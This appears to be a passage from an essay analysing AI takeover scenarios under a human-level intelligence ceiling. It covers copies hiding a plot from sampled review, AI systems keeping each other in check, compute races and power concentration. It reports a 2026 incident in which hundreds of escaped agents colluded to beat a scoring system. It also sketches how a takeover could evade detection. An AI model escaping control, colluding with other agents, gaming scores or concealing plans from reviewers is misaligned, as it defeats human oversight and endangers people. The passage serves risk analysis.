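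This reply requires a huge number of copies to keep a secret, which gets harder as the number grows. If 310 million copies were all hiding something, a 1% sample would include about three million of them. Even if only one in 10,000 of the sampled copies gave itself away, reviewers would have about 310 cases to find. The machines would do better to let a small group prepare while the rest worked normally, but then they would lose much of the advantage of numbers until the fighting started.

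*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a response on the EA Forum, raises more practical objections. No manager knows how to organise a million new employees who arrive in the same year. New inventions also need factories, trials, regulators' approval and customers before they earn much. At 2021 prices, 10^30 operations would have cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's yearly output, so the response predicts that governments will pay for the first human-level system and use it for military and strategic purposes. These obstacles would slow the machines' rise to power more than prevent it. The response still describes a takeover as plausible, and says it probably wouldn't require hundreds of millions of copies.

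Another common objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so their systems will keep each other in check. Karnofsky answers that this won't help if the systems cooperate against people. Until 2026 there was little evidence about whether separately run agents would cooperate without being told to. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately. Instead she found hundreds working in teams, including some that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

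Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full takeover by AI, which is a personal impression, not a measurement. About 95% of the agents were copies of the same model, most were trying to beat the same automatic scoring system, and METR found no sign that they were seeking power over people. The incident makes it harder to assume that copies of one model won't cooperate, but is much weaker evidence about whether models from rival companies would.

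In an interview published as *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky said that a person could make the entire case for extreme concern about AI while assuming that no machine would ever be smarter than a human. He also said that things might go well if safe AI systems outnumbered dangerous ones, since they could then keep them in check, as law-abiding people do with criminals. He added that safe systems could do the equivalent of thousands of years of AI safety research within a few months.

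If human-level intelligence were a ceiling, using safe AI systems to control dangerous ones would be more likely to work, because no dangerous system could outthink the safe ones. But the outcome would then depend on which kind was more numerous, so developers would need to be able to tell which systems were safe before making millions of copies.

### When rivals catch up

A ceiling would also change competition between the companies and countries developing AI. Suppose one company is a year ahead of the others. While capability is rising, its newest model can solve problems that no rival's model can. If its models stall at a ceiling, a rival that keeps improving will reach the same level a year later, and customers will find little difference between them. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* predicts that whoever builds the first human-level system will have a monopoly for only six months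 to two years. After that, other developers might run systems with much the same design.

Once everyone's models were equally capable, whoever had the most computing power would have the advantage, because algorithms are much easier to copy than chip factories or power stations. A company with ten times as many chips as its rival could run ten times as many copies of an equally efficient model. In research, that might make progress only about three times faster, because the copies would duplicate some of each other's work. In routine work, such as answering customers' questions, the company would get ten times as much done.

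Governments would have more reason to compete for chips and energy if machine intelligence stopped at the human level. The United States was already restricting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022, when nobody had human-level AI. If no country could get ahead by building smarter machines, such restrictions would be one of the few ways to keep a lead.

### Could a lead in speed last?

The opposing view is that the leader could pull too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Ord warns that when AI helps to build better AI, a rival only a few months behind may face a widening gap, which makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. He was writing about capability, but the gap can also widen with speed alone. A rival that is always six months behind has machines as fast as the leader's were six months ago, so the difference in speed depends on how quickly the leader's machines are getting faster.

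| Growth in machine speed | Leader's advantage over a rival six months behind |
|---|---|
| 1.4-fold a year | 1.2 times faster |
| One doubling a year | 1.4 times faster |
| One doubling every three months | 4 times faster |
| One doubling every month | 64 times faster |

At today's pace, a six-month lead in hardware is barely noticeable. But if machines designed their own chips and doubled their speed every month, a leader six months ahead could do in a week what would take its rival more than a year.

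But this advantage would shrink when growth slowed. Once the leader had the fastest hardware anyone could build, the rival would catch up six months later. To make the lead permanent, the leader would have to use those months to acquire something the rival couldn't get afterwards, such as control of the chip factories or a decisive military advantage. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* predicts strong pressure to do this, because the first country to build human-level AI wouldn't know how long its monopoly would last.

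Rivals would have good reasons to act early. They might steal the technology, attack the leader's data centres or rush out their own system with less safety work. If machines were no smarter than humans, rivals could also understand what the leader was doing, though perhaps too late. A permanent lead is possible, but speed alone wouldn't secure it. The leader would have to deny rivals the means to catch up before they reacted, and that would depend on politics and force as much as on computing.

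### Dangers with and without a ceiling

Many warnings about AI concern machines far more intelligent than people. Bostrom imagined a system with "cognitive superpowers" that could invent overwhelming weapons, manipulate people and make plans that nobody could foresee. A human-level ceiling would remove the worst of these dangers, because investigators with enough time could understand any plan a machine made, and engineers could figure out how any of its inventions worked and try to design a defence.

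Some of the danger would remain, because a plan can succeed even when people are capable of understanding it. Fraudsters fool intelligent people with tricks that are easy to follow once someone explains them. A machine that knew every field as well as a specialist could also make plans that no single person had the training to follow, and understanding one might take forty experts several months.

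A ceiling on intelligence would not slow the pace of events. If research moved ten times faster than it does now, a law that took two years to pass would be behind the technology by twenty years of progress at today's pace. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that he normally prefers to deal with problems as they appear, and that the case for planning ahead for AI depends largely on how fast it could move. Hutter expected people who stayed outside a fast machine society to become spectators. If the machines grew by turning more matter into computers, he thought people would soon compete with them for resources and lose.

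People could also lose their jobs to machines that did the work no better. If an accountant charges $60 for an hour's work and a machine does the same work for $1, her clients have a reason to switch even if the machine will never be better than she is. A ceiling on machine intelligence would protect her job only if clients preferred a person or the law required one. Some people would find work checking the machines, but employers would be under pressure to automate that too.

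Concentrated power may be the danger that a ceiling reduces least. Karnofsky thought that machines doing exactly what people wanted would still be "very scary", because whoever was ahead might have terrible aims. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse to cooperate. A ruler with millions of obedient machines would need far fewer of them, and the machines would only have to be as capable as the people they replaced. Replaying the machines' thoughts slowly wouldn't protect anyone from such a ruler, because it would show only that they were following orders.
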